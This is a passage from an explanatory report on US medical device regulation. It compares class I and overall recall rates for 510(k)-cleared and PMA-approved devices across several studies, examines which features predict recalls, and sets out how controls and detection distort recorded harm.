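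Hall, the law professor who defended the 510(k) route before the Senate, calculated recall rates for both routes. Hall counted 118 class I recalls in the same five years, including 95 of 510(k) devices and 16 of PMA devices. After dropping six of the 510(k) recalls for reasons such as counterfeiting, Hall divided the remaining 89 by 19,873 submissions to get a rate of 0.45%. The rate for PMA submissions was also below 0.5%, which would make the two tiers about equally safe.

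Hall's PMA figure is a share of all submissions, including supplements, which manufacturers file to change a device that already has a PMA. Sixteen recalls can be less than 0.5% of the total only if there were more than 3,200 submissions in five years, but the FDA approves only about 30 new PMA devices a year.

As Hall acknowledged, the dates also didn't match, since the recalls came from 2005 to 2009 but many of the products were older. In *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process*, an analysis for the Institute of Medicine, Maisel (2011) found that half of the 510(k) recalls in 2003–2009 concerned products cleared before 2003.

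Even the number of serious recalls was uncertain. For the same years, Zuckerman and colleagues counted 113, Hall counted 118, and GAO's *Medical Devices* (2011) reported 131. The count depends heavily on how one merges records. In an earlier study of recalls from 1983 to 1988, GAO reduced 3,127 FDA records to 1,635 recalls. In one case, a firm had recalled 110 models of a catheter on the same day for the same fault, and the FDA had given each model its own record.

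### Two estimates that favoured PMA devices

Two later papers compared recall rates for 510(k) and PMA devices. Somberg and colleagues (2014) reported that 510(k) devices were twice as likely to have a class I recall, and Day and colleagues (2016) reported that they were 11.5 times as likely to have a recall of any kind. If these findings were correct, the top tier would contain the safer products, at least after its controls had taken effect.

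*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) explains why neither estimate is reliable. Day and colleagues looked only at the 20 largest companies and assigned each company a single medical specialty, so every Medtronic device counted as orthopaedic. Somberg and colleagues did not adjust for how long each device had been on sale, although older devices have had more time to fail.

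The bigger problem is probably supplements again. Somberg and colleagues counted nearly 6,000 PMA devices over nine years and calculated a 0.45% chance of a class I recall. Dubin and colleagues found only 310 original approvals in ten years. The FDA's database lists a recall under the original PMA number even when a supplement introduced the fault, so a supplement counted as a separate device can never have a recall of its own, and including it lowers the calculated recall rate. Dubin and colleagues inferred from the totals that supplements had been counted, since the earlier papers did not report including them.

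### Following each device from its first day on the market

Dubin and colleagues hypothesised that 510(k) devices have a higher risk of recall than PMA devices. They downloaded records of every 510(k) clearance and every original PMA from 2008 to 2017. After accounting for devices listed under two specialties, they had 28,246 cleared devices and 310 approved ones. They looked up each device's recalls to the end of 2019, which gave two to twelve years of follow-up, and counted multiple recalls of the same device on the same date as one.

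The main measure was the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly devices in two groups have their first recall, counting at each moment only devices not yet recalled. This allows a fair comparison between a device from 2008 and one from 2017.

| | 510(k) clearance | PMA | Hazard ratio, PMA against 510(k) (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 | |
| With any recall | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) | 2.74 (2.19–3.44) |
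| With a class I recall | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) | 7.30 (4.39–12.13) |
| Estimated chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% | |
| Estimated chance of a class I recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% | |

The result was the opposite of the hypothesis. PMA devices were recalled nearly three times as fast, and had a class I recall about seven times as fast. The interval for class I recalls is wide because only 16 PMA devices had such a recall, but its lower end is still above four.

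The gap is larger for serious recalls than for recalls in general. About 19% of recalls of PMA devices were class I, the most serious category, compared with 5% of recalls of 510(k) devices. We would expect this if officials sort devices mainly by how much damage a failure would do.

However, some of the sevenfold difference arises because device class and recall class both take into account what happens to the patient if the device fails. A loose connection is likely to be rated more dangerous in a pacemaker than in a powered wheelchair, and that danger is also why pacemakers are in device class III. Hall points out that the two classes are still separate judgments, and that a tongue depressor contaminated with deadly bacteria would get a class I recall despite being in the lowest device class. The ratio of 2.74 for recalls of every class is less affected by the overlap between device class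 and recall class.

Another part of the difference comes from the mix of specialties. Heart devices have many class I recalls whichever route they take, and they made up 37% of the PMA group but only 13% of the 510(k) group. The counts by specialty allow a rough correction:

| | 510(k) devices with a class I recall | PMA devices with a class I recall | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular | 70 of 3,785 (1.8%) | 11 of 115 (9.6%) | 5.2 |
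| All other specialties | 146 of 24,461 (0.6%) | 5 of 195 (2.6%) | 4.3 |
| All devices | 216 of 28,246 (0.8%) | 16 of 310 (5.2%) | 6.7 |

Within each group, PMA devices still had four to five times the rate of 510(k) devices, though the second row includes only five PMA devices. In orthopaedics, 510(k) devices had the higher rate for recalls of any kind. Manufacturers recalled 11% of 510(k) devices (578 of 5,375) and 4% of PMA devices (one of 24), but a single PMA recall is too few to support a conclusion.

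### Scoring the top tier

The same counts give the other measures of how well a tier predicts harm. For class I recalls, taking PMA devices as the top tier:

Relative risk = (16 ÷ 310) ÷ (216 ÷ 28,246) = 5.16% ÷ 0.76% ≈ 6.7

Sensitivity = 16 ÷ (16 + 216) = 16 ÷ 232 ≈ 7%

The relative risk is slightly lower than the hazard ratio because it ignores time on the market.

The AUC is calculated by pairing each of the 232 devices that had a class I recall with each of the 28,324 that did not, which gives about 6.57 million pairs. In 6.8% of pairs (16 × 28,030), the device with the class I recall has a PMA and the other has 510(k) clearance, so the tiers rank them correctly. In 92.2%, both devices took the same route, so the tiers rank them equally. In the remaining 1.0%, the tiers rank them the wrong way round.

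AUC = 0.068 + ½ × 0.922 ≈ 0.53

For recalls of any kind, the relative risk is 2.5, the sensitivity is 3% and the AUC is 0.51.

PMA devices were more likely than 510(k) devices to have a class I recall, but a regulator who inspected only PMA devices would miss 93% of the devices that had one, because PMA devices were only 1.1% of the cohort. To make up half of the devices with a class I recall, PMA devices would need a recall rate 91 times the 510(k) rate, which means about 70% of them would have had one. Zuckerman and colleagues were alarmed that most serious recalls involve 510(k) devices, but this would happen under almost any system with such a small top tier.

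Their own data gave a higher sensitivity, 19%, and Hall's gave 14%. This may be partly because they counted recalls of devices of any age, while Dubin and colleagues followed only devices that were new in 2008 or later. For example, Medtronic recalled its Sprint Fidelis defibrillator lead in 2007. The lead had reached the market through a supplement to a PMA from the 1990s, so its recall falls outside Dubin's cohort. Long-lived PMA devices like this can add to the top tier's share of recalls for decades.

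### What counts as one device

Dubin and colleagues left supplements out of their count because the FDA treats them as modifications, not as new devices. This fixes the error in the earlier estimates but creates an imbalance in the other direction. A manufacturer that significantly changes a 510(k) device needs a new clearance, which counts as another device, while a manufacturer that changes a PMA device files a supplement, which isn't counted. The recall rates therefore compare single versions of 510(k) devices with whole families of versions of PMA devices.

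*Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues, 2023) followed 373 PMA devices from 2008–2019 through the end of 2021. These devices had 43 class I recalls. The FDA approved 10,776 supplements to them, most of which concerned manufacturing processes, though 1,635 changed the design or components. The 510(k) devices in the 2021 study had 269 class I recalls, or 0.95 per 100 devices. The table compares that rate with the PMA rate under three ways of counting.

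| What counts as a PMA device | Number | Class I recalls per 100 | Compared with 510(k) devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original approvals only | 373 | 11.5 | 12 times the rate |
| Originals and design or component changes | 2,008 | 2.1 | 2.2 times the rate |
| Originals and all supplements | 11,149 | 0.4 | 0.4 times the rate |

These comparisons are rough because the two cohorts cover slightly different years and the figures include every recall, while the relative risk of 6.7 is based on counting each device once. Still, the last row is close to what Somberg and colleagues reported, with 510(k) devices about 2.5 times as likely to have a class I recall. This supports the view that supplements produced their result.

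The middle row is the closest to a like-for-like comparison, but it probably overcorrects. A recall counts five times if the fault affects five versions of a 510(k) device, each with its own clearance, but only once if it affects five versions of a PMA device. The true ratio for class I recalls is probably between 2 and 12, with the higher rate in the top tier.

When recalls of all classes are counted, whether PMA devices have a higher recall rate than 510(k) devices depends on the denominator. The 373 PMA devices had 193 recalls, or 52 per 100 original approvals, compared with 18 per 100 for 510(k) devices. If the denominator also includes design and component changes, the PMA rate falls to 10 per 100. The US evidence is much stronger for the claim that the top tier has more serious recalls than for the claim that it has more recalls overall.

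### Comparing device classes directly

All these studies use the route to market as an imperfect stand-in for device class. Some device class III products have reached the market through 510(k) clearance, and the exempt products that make up most of device class I do not appear in the databases that Dubin and colleagues used. Exempt products can still cause harm, as the eight in the first study show, but their recall rate cannot be calculated without a count of how many there are.

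GAO's study of the 1980s covers all three device classes. It compares each class's share of 1,635 recalls with its share of the devices already on the market in 1976, when Congress created the classification system.

| Device class | Share of pre-1976 devices | Share of recalls, 1983–88 | Recall share ÷ device share |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 38% | 17% | 0.4 |
| II | 53% | 74% | 1.4 |
| III | 9% | 9% | 1.0 |

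Relative to its size, the lowest device class had the fewest recalls, as the risk tiers would predict, but the middle class had more than the highest. Tanning equipment was the most frequently recalled product, with 33 recalls, followed by ventilators with 31. GAO gives sunbeds as an example of a medium-risk device. Many of the tanning recalls may have had little to do with serious danger, such as those of booths with 60-minute timers where the rules required 15 minutes.

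The order may be different for the 48 class I recalls. Device class II accounted for 67% of them, 1.3 times its share of devices. That comparison is weak because the device count leaves out everything that came onto the market after 1976. GAO also found that device class III products were more likely to be among the most serious recalls than among the others, as in the later cohort.

GAO also found that PMA accounted for about 6% of the roughly 36,000 devices and modifications that the FDA had reviewed since 1976, and for 5% of the recalled devices. On these figures, the two routes appear to have similar recall rates, as they did in Hall's testimony. In both cases, the denominator includes modifications as well as devices.

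Maisel's analysis avoids that difficulty by staying within the 510(k) route, where the same rule for counting versions applies to every device. Device class III products made up 5.6% of the 510(k) devices with a recall and 1.7% of those without one. About 6% of all the devices had a recall, so the recall rate for device class III products was roughly three times that of the other 510(k) devices. The comparison doesn't separate serious recalls from minor ones, and it includes only the unusual device class III products allowed through the lighter route. But it is good evidence that device class helps predict recalls even when the type of review is the same.

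### Newer cohorts and other countries

More recent American studies give similar rates, although none follows devices from both routes in a single cohort. In the 2023 paper, 26.0% of the PMA devices had a recall and 5.4% had a class I recall. Most of these devices were also in the 2021 study, so some agreement between the two is expected.

For 510(k) devices, Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k) Pathway*, matched all 48,376 devices cleared from 2008 to 2023 with the recall database. They found that 11.1% had a recall, close to the earlier 10.7%. Dividing the 26.0% by 11.1% gives a relative risk of 2.3, compared with 2.5 in the 2021 study. Dhawan and colleagues report class I recalls only for plastic surgery devices, 0.3% of which had one.

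In *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices*, Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues (2026) found higher recall rates in the top tier. They studied 193 devices that the FDA approved through PMA between 2014 and 2023. Craven (2026) reports in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* that by July 2025, 35.2% of these devices had had a serious recall and 10.4% had had a class I recall.

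The difference probably comes from the choice of devices. Mooghali and colleagues included only devices that treat patients, and more than half of those were for the heart. The 2021 cohort also included diagnostic products, including 73 PMA devices in microbiology and pathology, none of which had a class I recall. Recall rates can vary a good deal within a tier, which the tier's average doesn't show.

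Most heart devices with serious recalls still come from the 510(k) route. *Class I Recalls of Cardiovascular Devices* (American College of Cardiology, 2024) describes a study of 157 heart devices with class I recalls between 2013 and 2022, of which 71% had 510(k) clearance and 29% had a PMA. But PMA devices were only about 3% of the new heart devices in the 2021 cohort, so their share of serious recalls was far larger than their share of the market.

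Evidence from Europe is thinner. A systematic review, *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, describes a study by Heneghan and colleagues of 447 safety alerts that the British regulator issued from 2006 to 2010. High-risk devices accounted for 13% of the alerts and low-risk devices for 30%. Alert rates can't be compared without the number of devices in each tier, so these figures show only that the top tier's sensitivity was low in Britain too.

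*Quality analysis of manufacturer's incident reports regarding medical devices* (Simunovic, Kranjcec and colleagues, 2023) examines 578 initial incident reports that manufacturers sent to the Croatian regulator from 2012 to May 2021. It gives each EU risk class's share of the reports and its number of entries in the national device database, which allows a rough calculation of report rates by class. The four main EU classes, from lowest to highest risk, are I, IIa, IIb and III. Active implants such as pacemakers were a separate category at the time.

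| EU risk class | Share of reports | Database entries | Reports per 10,000 entries (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2.1% | 2,915 | 40 |
| IIa | 9.8% | 110,958 | 5 |
| IIb | 29.4% | 95,273 | 18 |
| III | 16.3% | 56,279 | 17 |
| Active implants | 12.4% | 670 | 1,100 |

If the top tier includes active implants, its reporting rate is more than two and a half times that of classes IIa and IIb combined. Without them, the rate for class III is no higher than for class IIb. The high rate for class I is doubtful because it is based on about a dozen reports and may only reflect how few low-risk devices are in the database.

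The remaining reports concerned laboratory and home tests, which have their own categories. One of these, with only 635 entries, accounted for 16% of all reports, almost as many as all of class III. Simunovic and colleagues suggest that this is because the category includes blood sugar meters, and Croatia has about 310,000 registered diabetes patients. They also warn of extensive underreporting. Active implants have a high rate in both the Croatian and American figures, but the Croatian figures are too rough to confirm any particular ratio.

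### How far recalls can stand in for harm

Closer monitoring could explain part of the higher recall rate in the top tier. Dubin and colleagues note that PMA devices are studied more often after approval. For monitoring to explain the whole relative risk of 2.5 for any recall, manufacturers of 510(k) devices would have to find faults only 40% as often as manufacturers of PMA devices, which is conceivable for minor faults. To explain the relative risk of 6.7 for class I recalls, they would have to find dangerous faults only 15% as often. This is harder to believe, because a fault that can kill is more likely to be discovered without a formal study.

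PMA devices had the higher rate of serious recalls even after their manufacturers had provided clinical evidence and passed the FDA's most demanding review. If that review prevents any failures, it narrows the gap in recall rates, and the difference in inherent risk between the tiers is larger than the recalls suggest.

None of the American recall rates accounts for how many patients use each device. Among GAO's class I recalls from the 1980s, one covered five radiotherapy machines with software that could deliver fatal overdoses, and another covered 74,000 units of a breathing-circuit component, but each counts as one recall. People are also more likely to notice faults in widely used devices, and Dubin and colleagues could not adjust for this.

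Recall class can be a poor guide to how much harm a device did. Dubin and colleagues compare two 510(k) devices that the FDA cleared in the same year, a surgical stapler and DePuy's ASR metal-on-metal hip implant. The stapler later had a class I recall and the implant only a class II recall, but in their judgment the implant did far more harm to public health. Some harmful products are never recalled. Bayer withdrew Essure, a permanent birth control implant, without a formal recall, so it would count as a success in these statistics.

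Maisel's data suggest that recalls can miss much of the harm involving devices. Only 30% of reports of deaths involving 510(k) devices, and 34% of reports of injuries, concerned devices that had a recall. An adverse event report does not prove that the device caused the death, since patients can die during the use of a device that worked as intended. Comparing device classes by deaths could still give quite different results from comparing them by recalls, but the FDA's adverse event reports are too incomplete for a comparison by deaths.

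## What predicts recalls within a device class

Most 510(k) devices are in class II, so device class does little to separate recalled devices from the rest. *Harmonizing Safety and Speed* (Zhalechian, Saghafian and Robles, 2024) traced recalls up to 2021 for 31,904 devices submitted for 510(k) clearance between 2008 and 2020. Class II devices were 3.9 times as likely to be recalled as class I devices (10.6% compared with 2.7%). But because 97% of the devices were in class II, device class predicts recalls with an AUC of only 0.51.

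Product type is a better predictor of recalls. In the same data, 28% of CT scanners, 16% of all radiology devices and 2% of physical medicine devices had a recall. Dhawan and colleagues found a recall rate of 6.2% for plastic surgery devices, compared with about 11% for other 510(k) devices.

However, some factors may predict recalls without predicting harm. In Zhalechian and colleagues' data, the recall rate was 11.8% for devices from American manufacturers and 1.8% for devices from South Korean ones. The researchers suspect that much of this gap comes from more frequent factory inspections and a greater threat of lawsuits in the United States, which lead firms to find and report more faults.

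### Life-sustaining use and the type of application

Many implants and life-sustaining devices are in class II, although class III is the default for them. Among the 510(k) devices that Zhalechian and colleagues studied, 24% of those that sustain or support life had a recall, compared with 10% of the others. Implants had almost the same recall rate as other devices (9.8% against 10.5%), though a fault in an implant may still do more damage, since removing the implant can require surgery.

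Maisel's analysis for the Institute of Medicine compared 510(k) devices recalled in 2003–2009 with those that were not. The shares below are Maisel's, and the relative risks are approximate conversions that assume about 6% of all the devices were recalled.

| Feature | Share of devices with a recall | Share of devices without one | Approximate relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-sustaining use | 8.5% | 3.2% | 2.5 |
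| Special application | 34.2% | 22.3% | 1.7 |
| Third-party review | 9.9% | 7.3% | 1.4 |

A manufacturer can file a Special application when it modifies its own device and has suitable procedures to control and validate the design. In third-party review, an outside organisation examines the application before the FDA decides. Maisel compared one feature at a time, so the comparison does not show that outside reviewers are less careful. They may handle more of the product types that have many recalls.

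### The predicate's record

Within the 510(k) route, the strongest predictor of a recall is an earlier recall of the predicate. A device that has had a class I recall can still serve as a predicate. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined 156 devices that had a class I recall between 2017 and 2021. It identified predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those 127 (44%) relied on a predicate that had also had a class I recall.

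The FDA had cleared 265 newer devices using 104 of the 156 recalled devices as predicates. Devices based on a predicate with a class I recall were 6.4 times as likely to have a later class I recall as devices based on matched control predicates (95% interval 3.6 to 11.4). This is close to the relative risk of 6.7 between PMA and 510(k) devices, although the two figures come from different periods and study designs. Among 510(k) devices, the predicate's recall record may therefore predict recalls about as well as the route to market does across both routes.

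A new device can inherit a design fault from its predicate, which would explain the link between their recalls. But a fault in a component they share can also cause both recalls. And some of the newer devices may have been cleared before their predicate was recalled, in which case reviewers could not have known about the recall.

A University of Minnesota research brief describes a larger study, by Everhart and colleagues, of more than 35,000 devices cleared from 2003 to 2018. They used software to extract each device's predicates from public documents, then estimated how the chance of a class I or II recall varied with features of those predicates. Overall, 11.4% of devices had such a recall. Citing three or more predicates with ongoing recalls raised the probability by 9.3 percentage points (95% interval 2.8 to 15.8). Fewer than 1% of devices cited that many, so they can account for only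 a percent or two of recalls.

Past recalls of a device's predicates are a more common signal that the device will be recalled. In Zhalechian and colleagues' data, the predicates of a device that was later recalled had an average of 1.22 class II recalls between them, compared with 0.39 for other devices. Recent predicate recalls predicted later recalls better than old ones did, perhaps because manufacturers had already fixed the older faults. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among AI-enabled devices, where a recalled predicate was linked to earlier adverse event reports.

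Everhart et al. and Zhalechian et al. both found more recalls among devices with newer predicates. There has been little time to find faults in a predicate that has been on sale for only a year, so equivalence to it is weaker evidence of safety. Devices whose applications cite many predicates also have more recalls, but Maisel cautions that many of these applications cover several products, especially in diagnostic testing, so there are more products in which a fault could occur.

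### Modifications to an approved device

PMA devices have no predicates, but manufacturers modify them often. In the 2023 study of 373 PMA devices, Dubin and colleagues found a median of 2.5 approved supplements per device per year. They modelled the time to each recall, accounting for the number of supplements, the number of panel-track supplements, and whether the device was for the heart. Panel-track supplements mainly cover new uses and some major design changes, and are the only supplements that require clinical data.

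Each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher hazard of any recall (95% interval 15% to 44%) and a 32% higher hazard of a class I recall (6% to 64%). The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the model used the square root of the number of supplements and the paper doesn't explain how the result was converted into an effect per supplement.

Dubin and colleagues compared devices with more and fewer supplements, not modified devices with unmodified ones. Medtech Insight's *Study: Recall Risk Tied To Device Modifications* misreported their finding, stating that modified devices were about 30% more likely to have a recall than devices under their original PMA.

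In one case, the records suggest how a modification might lead to a recall. In 2010 the FDA approved a supplement for the HeartMate II, a pump that assists a failing heart. The supplement described a design change near the bend relief, a part that keeps a tube from kinking. In 2012 the pump had a class I recall because bend reliefs were becoming disconnected. The recall database does not link the two events, and Dubin and colleagues say such links are usually impossible to establish from public records.

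Popular devices may also have more supplements and more recalls because more people use them, and Dubin and colleagues could not adjust for use. The number of supplements is also not known when a device first goes on sale, so it could not improve the initial classification. It could only help a regulator decide which devices to examine again.

Panel-track supplements had no clear association with recalls after adjustment. Dubin and colleagues suggest that the clinical data may offer some protection. But only 132 of the more than 10,000 supplements were panel-track, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

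### Few signals among high-risk devices

Mooghali and colleagues, a group led from Yale, found far fewer predictors. They compared the 68 devices that had a serious recall with the rest of their sample of 193 PMA devices. According to Craven, most characteristics of the devices, their clinical studies and their regulatory review had no statistically significant association with serious recalls. Mooghali and colleagues concluded that evaluation before approval has limited power to predict safety afterwards.

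There were some exceptions:

| Characteristic | Outcome | Rate with it | Rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports or sustains life | Serious recall | 46.7% | 30.1% |
| Supports or sustains life | Class I recall | 23.3% | 4.5% |
| Heart device | Class I recall | 16.2% | 4.3% |
| FDA required a study after approval | Serious recall | 40.0% | 22.6% |

Life-sustaining use predicts class I recalls quite well. Of the 60 life-sustaining devices, 14 had a class I recall, compared with 6 of the other 133. Used alone, this predictor has a sensitivity of 70% and an AUC of 0.72, much better than the AUC of 0.53 for the split between PMA and 510(k) devices. But the two AUCs come from different samples and use different outcomes, and 20 class I recalls are too few to estimate the 0.72 precisely.

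The required studies are harder to interpret. The FDA may ask for them when it has doubts about a device, which would show that its reviewers can recognise trouble in advance. Or the studies may reveal faults that would otherwise go unnoticed.

The design of the main clinical study was also associated with class I recalls. The rate was 33.3% for devices tested in a single group with no comparison and 6.3% for those tested against a control group studied at the same time. This is limited evidence for better trials, because the published percentages are consistent with three class I recalls among only nine devices in the first group.

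The small number of recalls probably explains many of the null results too. Suppose a characteristic divides the 193 devices into two equal groups. The 20 class I recalls would have to split about 15 to 5 between the groups for the difference to be significant on a standard test. A characteristic that doubled the risk would produce a split of about 13 to 7 on average, so the study would usually miss it.

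Another reason is range restriction, which makes a factor look like a weaker predictor in a group already selected on that factor. For example, height is a poor predictor of who scores most in professional basketball, because nearly all the players are tall. Similarly, every device in the Yale sample was hazardous enough to need a PMA, so a measure of risk is less able to distinguish between them than between the devices in the 510(k) data, which range from dental products to ventilators.

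The Yale group also could not test the best predictor from the 510(k) studies, because PMA devices have no predicates. The null results therefore don't contradict Kadakia's or Everhart's findings, which concern different information about a different group of devices.

### What causes recalls

Facts known at market entry can't predict faults that arise later, such as when a supplier changes a material or a factory worker makes a mistake. How much this limits prediction depends on the share of recalls that such faults cause. The FDA assigns a cause to each recall, and several studies have counted these causes, including a study of heart devices with class I recalls that Cardiovascular Business describes in *Most recalled cardiovascular devices gained FDA approval with little to no clinical evidence*.

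| Recalls studied | Design | Manufacturing or process control |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) devices, 2003–2009 (Maisel) | 28% | 29% |
| PMA devices approved 2008–2019 (Dubin and colleagues) | 29% | 11% |
| The same devices, class I recalls only | 53% | 12% |
| Therapeutic PMA devices approved 2014–2023 (Mooghali and colleagues) | 37% | 19% |
| Heart devices, class I recalls, 2013–2022 (Cardiovascular Business) | 31% | 16% |

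Design is the largest or nearly the largest cause in every row, and accounts for over half of the class I recalls of PMA devices. Mooghali and colleagues attributed 72% of recalls to causes from before approval and only 11% to causes that arose after approval. On those figures, most of the faults were already present when the FDA approved the device, and the FDA did not find them in its review.

One reason is that the studies were short. According to Craven, the main clinical studies followed patients for a median of six to nine months, but the median recall came 2.6 years after approval. A lead that breaks after two years of bending inside the body would pass a nine-month trial.

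Causes that arise after clearance matter more for 510(k) devices. Maisel attributed 12% of recalls to poorly controlled changes, such as a new vendor or procedure, and another 7% to errors by individual employees. Some of the manufacturing problems behind 29% of recalls probably also began after clearance.

These categories are not very reliable. Dubin and colleagues found 27 causes in their data, some with overlapping names such as "device design" and "component design". A device for treating brain aneurysms could fracture during implantation, and the FDA listed the cause as process control, for reasons that are unclear from the record. A "design" fault can also come from a modification made years after approval, as may have happened with the HeartMate II.

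### Models that predict recalls

Zhalechian and colleagues combined these signals in a machine learning model. It uses only information available when a manufacturer applies for clearance, including the type of product, its country of origin, and the number, age and recall history of its predicates. They trained the model on 70% of the devices and tested it on the other 30%.

The model's AUC on the test devices was 0.76, and 0.78 for class I recalls. Simple logistic regression also reached 0.76, so the gain over device class comes mainly from the additional information rather than from using a more complex model.

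These figures may somewhat overstate how well the model would work for a regulator, who would have to predict recalls of new devices using only past data. Zhalechian and colleagues divided the devices at random, instead of training on earlier years and testing on later ones, to keep the proportion of recalls stable in both groups. The model could therefore learn from devices cleared after the ones it was tested on, including closely related devices with the same fault.

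*A Deep Learning Approach for Predicting FDA's 510(k) Medical Device Recalls* covers earlier predicates as well as the immediate ones. Its model, DeepPredicate, analyses the citation network among 45,398 devices cleared between 2003 and 2020, including how it changed over time. The Carlson School of Management, where the researchers work, reports that the model improved recall prediction by 6.56 percentage points.

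Other models use evidence gathered after a device goes on sale. Zhalechian and colleagues cite a 2018 model by Mukherjee and Sinha that predicts recalls from adverse event reports. In *A Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Medical Device Recall*, Slivinskis, Maluli and Broder (2024) set out to predict FDA recalls from public data, hoping to identify dangerous devices early without taking safe ones out of use.

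That balance is difficult because serious recalls are rare. Among 10,000 510(k) devices, about 80 would have a class I recall. A hypothetical model that correctly flagged 90% of these and correctly passed 90% of the rest would flag 72 of the 80 along with 992 other devices, or about 14 false alarms for each correct warning. That rate might be acceptable if a warning led to a closer look, but not if it led to a ban.

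Some research described as recall prediction analyzes only recalls that have already happened. *RecallRisk-BERT* (2026) presents a model that infers a recall's severity and cause from the text of its record, and mentions an earlier model that identified the type of failure in software recalls with about 84% accuracy. Such tools could help officials sort cases, but they do not predict which devices will fail. Accuracy can also mislead when one category is much more common than the others. For example, assigning every recall in GAO's data to recall class II would be correct 88% of the time.

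### Combining a device's class with its record

Device class and a product's record seem to capture different parts of risk. In Dubin and colleagues' adjusted results, heart devices had 3.5 times the hazard of a class I recall, but no clear increase in recalls overall. Additional supplements raised the hazards of a class I recall and of any recall by similar amounts. This suggests that the part of the body a device treats mainly affects how severe a failure would be, while frequent changes affect how likely a failure is. Officials assign device classes largely by severity, so a record of changes and past recalls adds information about likelihood.

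Zhalechian and colleagues propose using their model to divide 510(k) applications into three groups by predicted risk. The FDA would clear the low-risk group and reject the high-risk group after a brief check, and its experts would concentrate on the applications in between. In their simulation, this reduced the recall rate, which was 10.3%, by about a third and the FDA's workload by 40%. The estimate assumes that the FDA would reject devices because of a forecast, but the legal test is whether a device is substantially equivalent to its predicate. It would be easier to use the model's predictions only to decide which applications get the most attention.

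Using predicates to predict recalls would require better records. Zhalechian and colleagues had to extract predicates from application summaries because the FDA publishes no structured data linking devices to their predicates. According to the University of Minnesota, manufacturers do not have to disclose that a predicate is being recalled.

In an editorial described by Medtech Insight, Caughron and Dhruva propose limiting how many supplements a PMA device can have without new clinical safety data. The limit would depend on the device's class, its intended use and how much it had changed. Regulators would still have to rely on the category alone for products with no predecessor. In the Yale sample, 29.5% of the devices were the first of their kind.

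## How the controls attached to a tier change the harm observed

Officials assign device classes largely by inherent risk, the risk before controls are applied, while recalls reflect residual risk, the risk that remains afterward. Recalls alone therefore cannot show whether the tiers rank inherent risk correctly.

Reports of serious injuries have the same problem. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) counted reports to the FDA of deaths, hospitalisations and life-threatening events between 1992 and 2019. Among device types with at least one such report, the average number of reports per type was 26 in device class I, 344 in class II and 2,871 in class III. The averages rise with device class, as the classes predict, but the counts do not account for exposure or closer monitoring. A single device type also supplied at least about 40% of the device class III reports.

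### Splitting recorded harm into its parts

Four quantities determine how much harm ends up on record:

Recorded harm = exposure × inherent rate × (1 − effect of controls) × chance of detection

- Exposure is how much people use the products. For recalls, it can be the number of products on sale.
- The inherent rate is the harm per unit of exposure that would occur with no controls.
- The effect of controls is the share of that harm the controls prevent, from 0 if they are useless to 1 if they prevent all of it.
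- The chance of detection is the share of the remaining harm that someone notices, traces to the product and reports.

Even with controls, the pressure cookers in the first section burst 20 times a year. If hospitals reported half of those bursts, the record would show 10.

In practice, controls also affect exposure and detection. A registry that follows patients after surgery is a control, but it also makes harm more likely to be detected. A demanding review keeps some products off the market, which reduces exposure.

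The table applies the formula to three invented cases. Each tier has 1,000 products on sale, and the harm is a dangerous fault that leads to a recall.

| Case | Tier | Inherent rate | Effect of controls | Chance of detection | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good controls | Top | 40% | 95% | 50% | 10 |
| | Lower | 4% | 50% | 50% | 10 |
| Useless controls, close monitoring | Top | 4% | 0% | 75% | 30 |
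| | Lower | 4% | 0% | 25% | 10 |
| Good controls, more dangerous top tier | Top | 60% | 90% | 50% | 30 |
| | Lower | 4% | 50% | 50% | 10 |

In the case with good controls, officials ranked the products correctly. Without controls, top-tier products would be ten times as likely as lower-tier products to have a dangerous fault. The controls reduce the share of products with such a fault to 2% in both tiers. Manufacturers find half of these faults, so the recall rate is 1% in both tiers. A critic who looked only at recalls would conclude that the tier predicts nothing, and might propose removing the controls that made the products safer.

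In the case where the controls prevent no faults, the officials' sorting is no better than random, and 4% of products in each tier have a fault. But top-tier manufacturers find three-quarters of their faults and the others find a quarter, so the recall rates are 3% and 1%, and the top tier looks three times as dangerous.

In the last case, the recall rates are also 3% and 1%, but the underlying facts are the opposite. Top-tier products are inherently 15 times as dangerous, the controls work well, and both groups of manufacturers are equally good at finding faults. Someone who has only the recall rates can't tell whether to keep the tier or abolish it.

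The earlier formula for recorded relative risk allowed only for differences in detection. With controls included, and harm measured per unit of exposure, it becomes:

Recorded relative risk = inherent relative risk × (share of harm that gets past controls in the top tier ÷ share that gets past them in the lower tier) × (chance of detection in the top tier ÷ chance in the lower tier)

The recalls in a database depend on how dangerous the devices inherently are, how well controls prevent faults, and how well the remaining faults are detected. In the 2021 cohort of Dubin and colleagues, PMA devices were 6.7 times as likely as 510(k) devices to have a class I recall. If controls prevent 90% of dangerous faults in PMA devices and 50% in 510(k) devices, and detection is equal, PMA devices are inherently more than 30 times as dangerous. If the controls are equally effective but detection is twice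 as good for PMA devices, the inherent ratio is only about 3.4. Each tier comes with its own controls and monitoring, so a comparison of recall rates between tiers mixes their effects with that of inherent danger, a problem epidemiologists call confounding.

### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

A better comparison would keep the inherent rate of harm the same while the controls change. Regulators sometimes move a type of product to another tier, so researchers can compare the harm recorded before and after. The products are much the same, so a jump in harm would suggest that the old controls had been preventing some harm.

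Another approach compares near-identical products on either side of a tier boundary. For example, the FDA moved soft contact lenses for daily wear to device class II in the 1990s but left extended-wear lenses in device class III. The comparison works best when officials use a numerical score with a cutoff, because products just above and just below the cutoff should hardly differ. The FDA used such a score in the 1990s to choose device types for lighter rules, but Rogers found too few types near the cutoff for this comparison.

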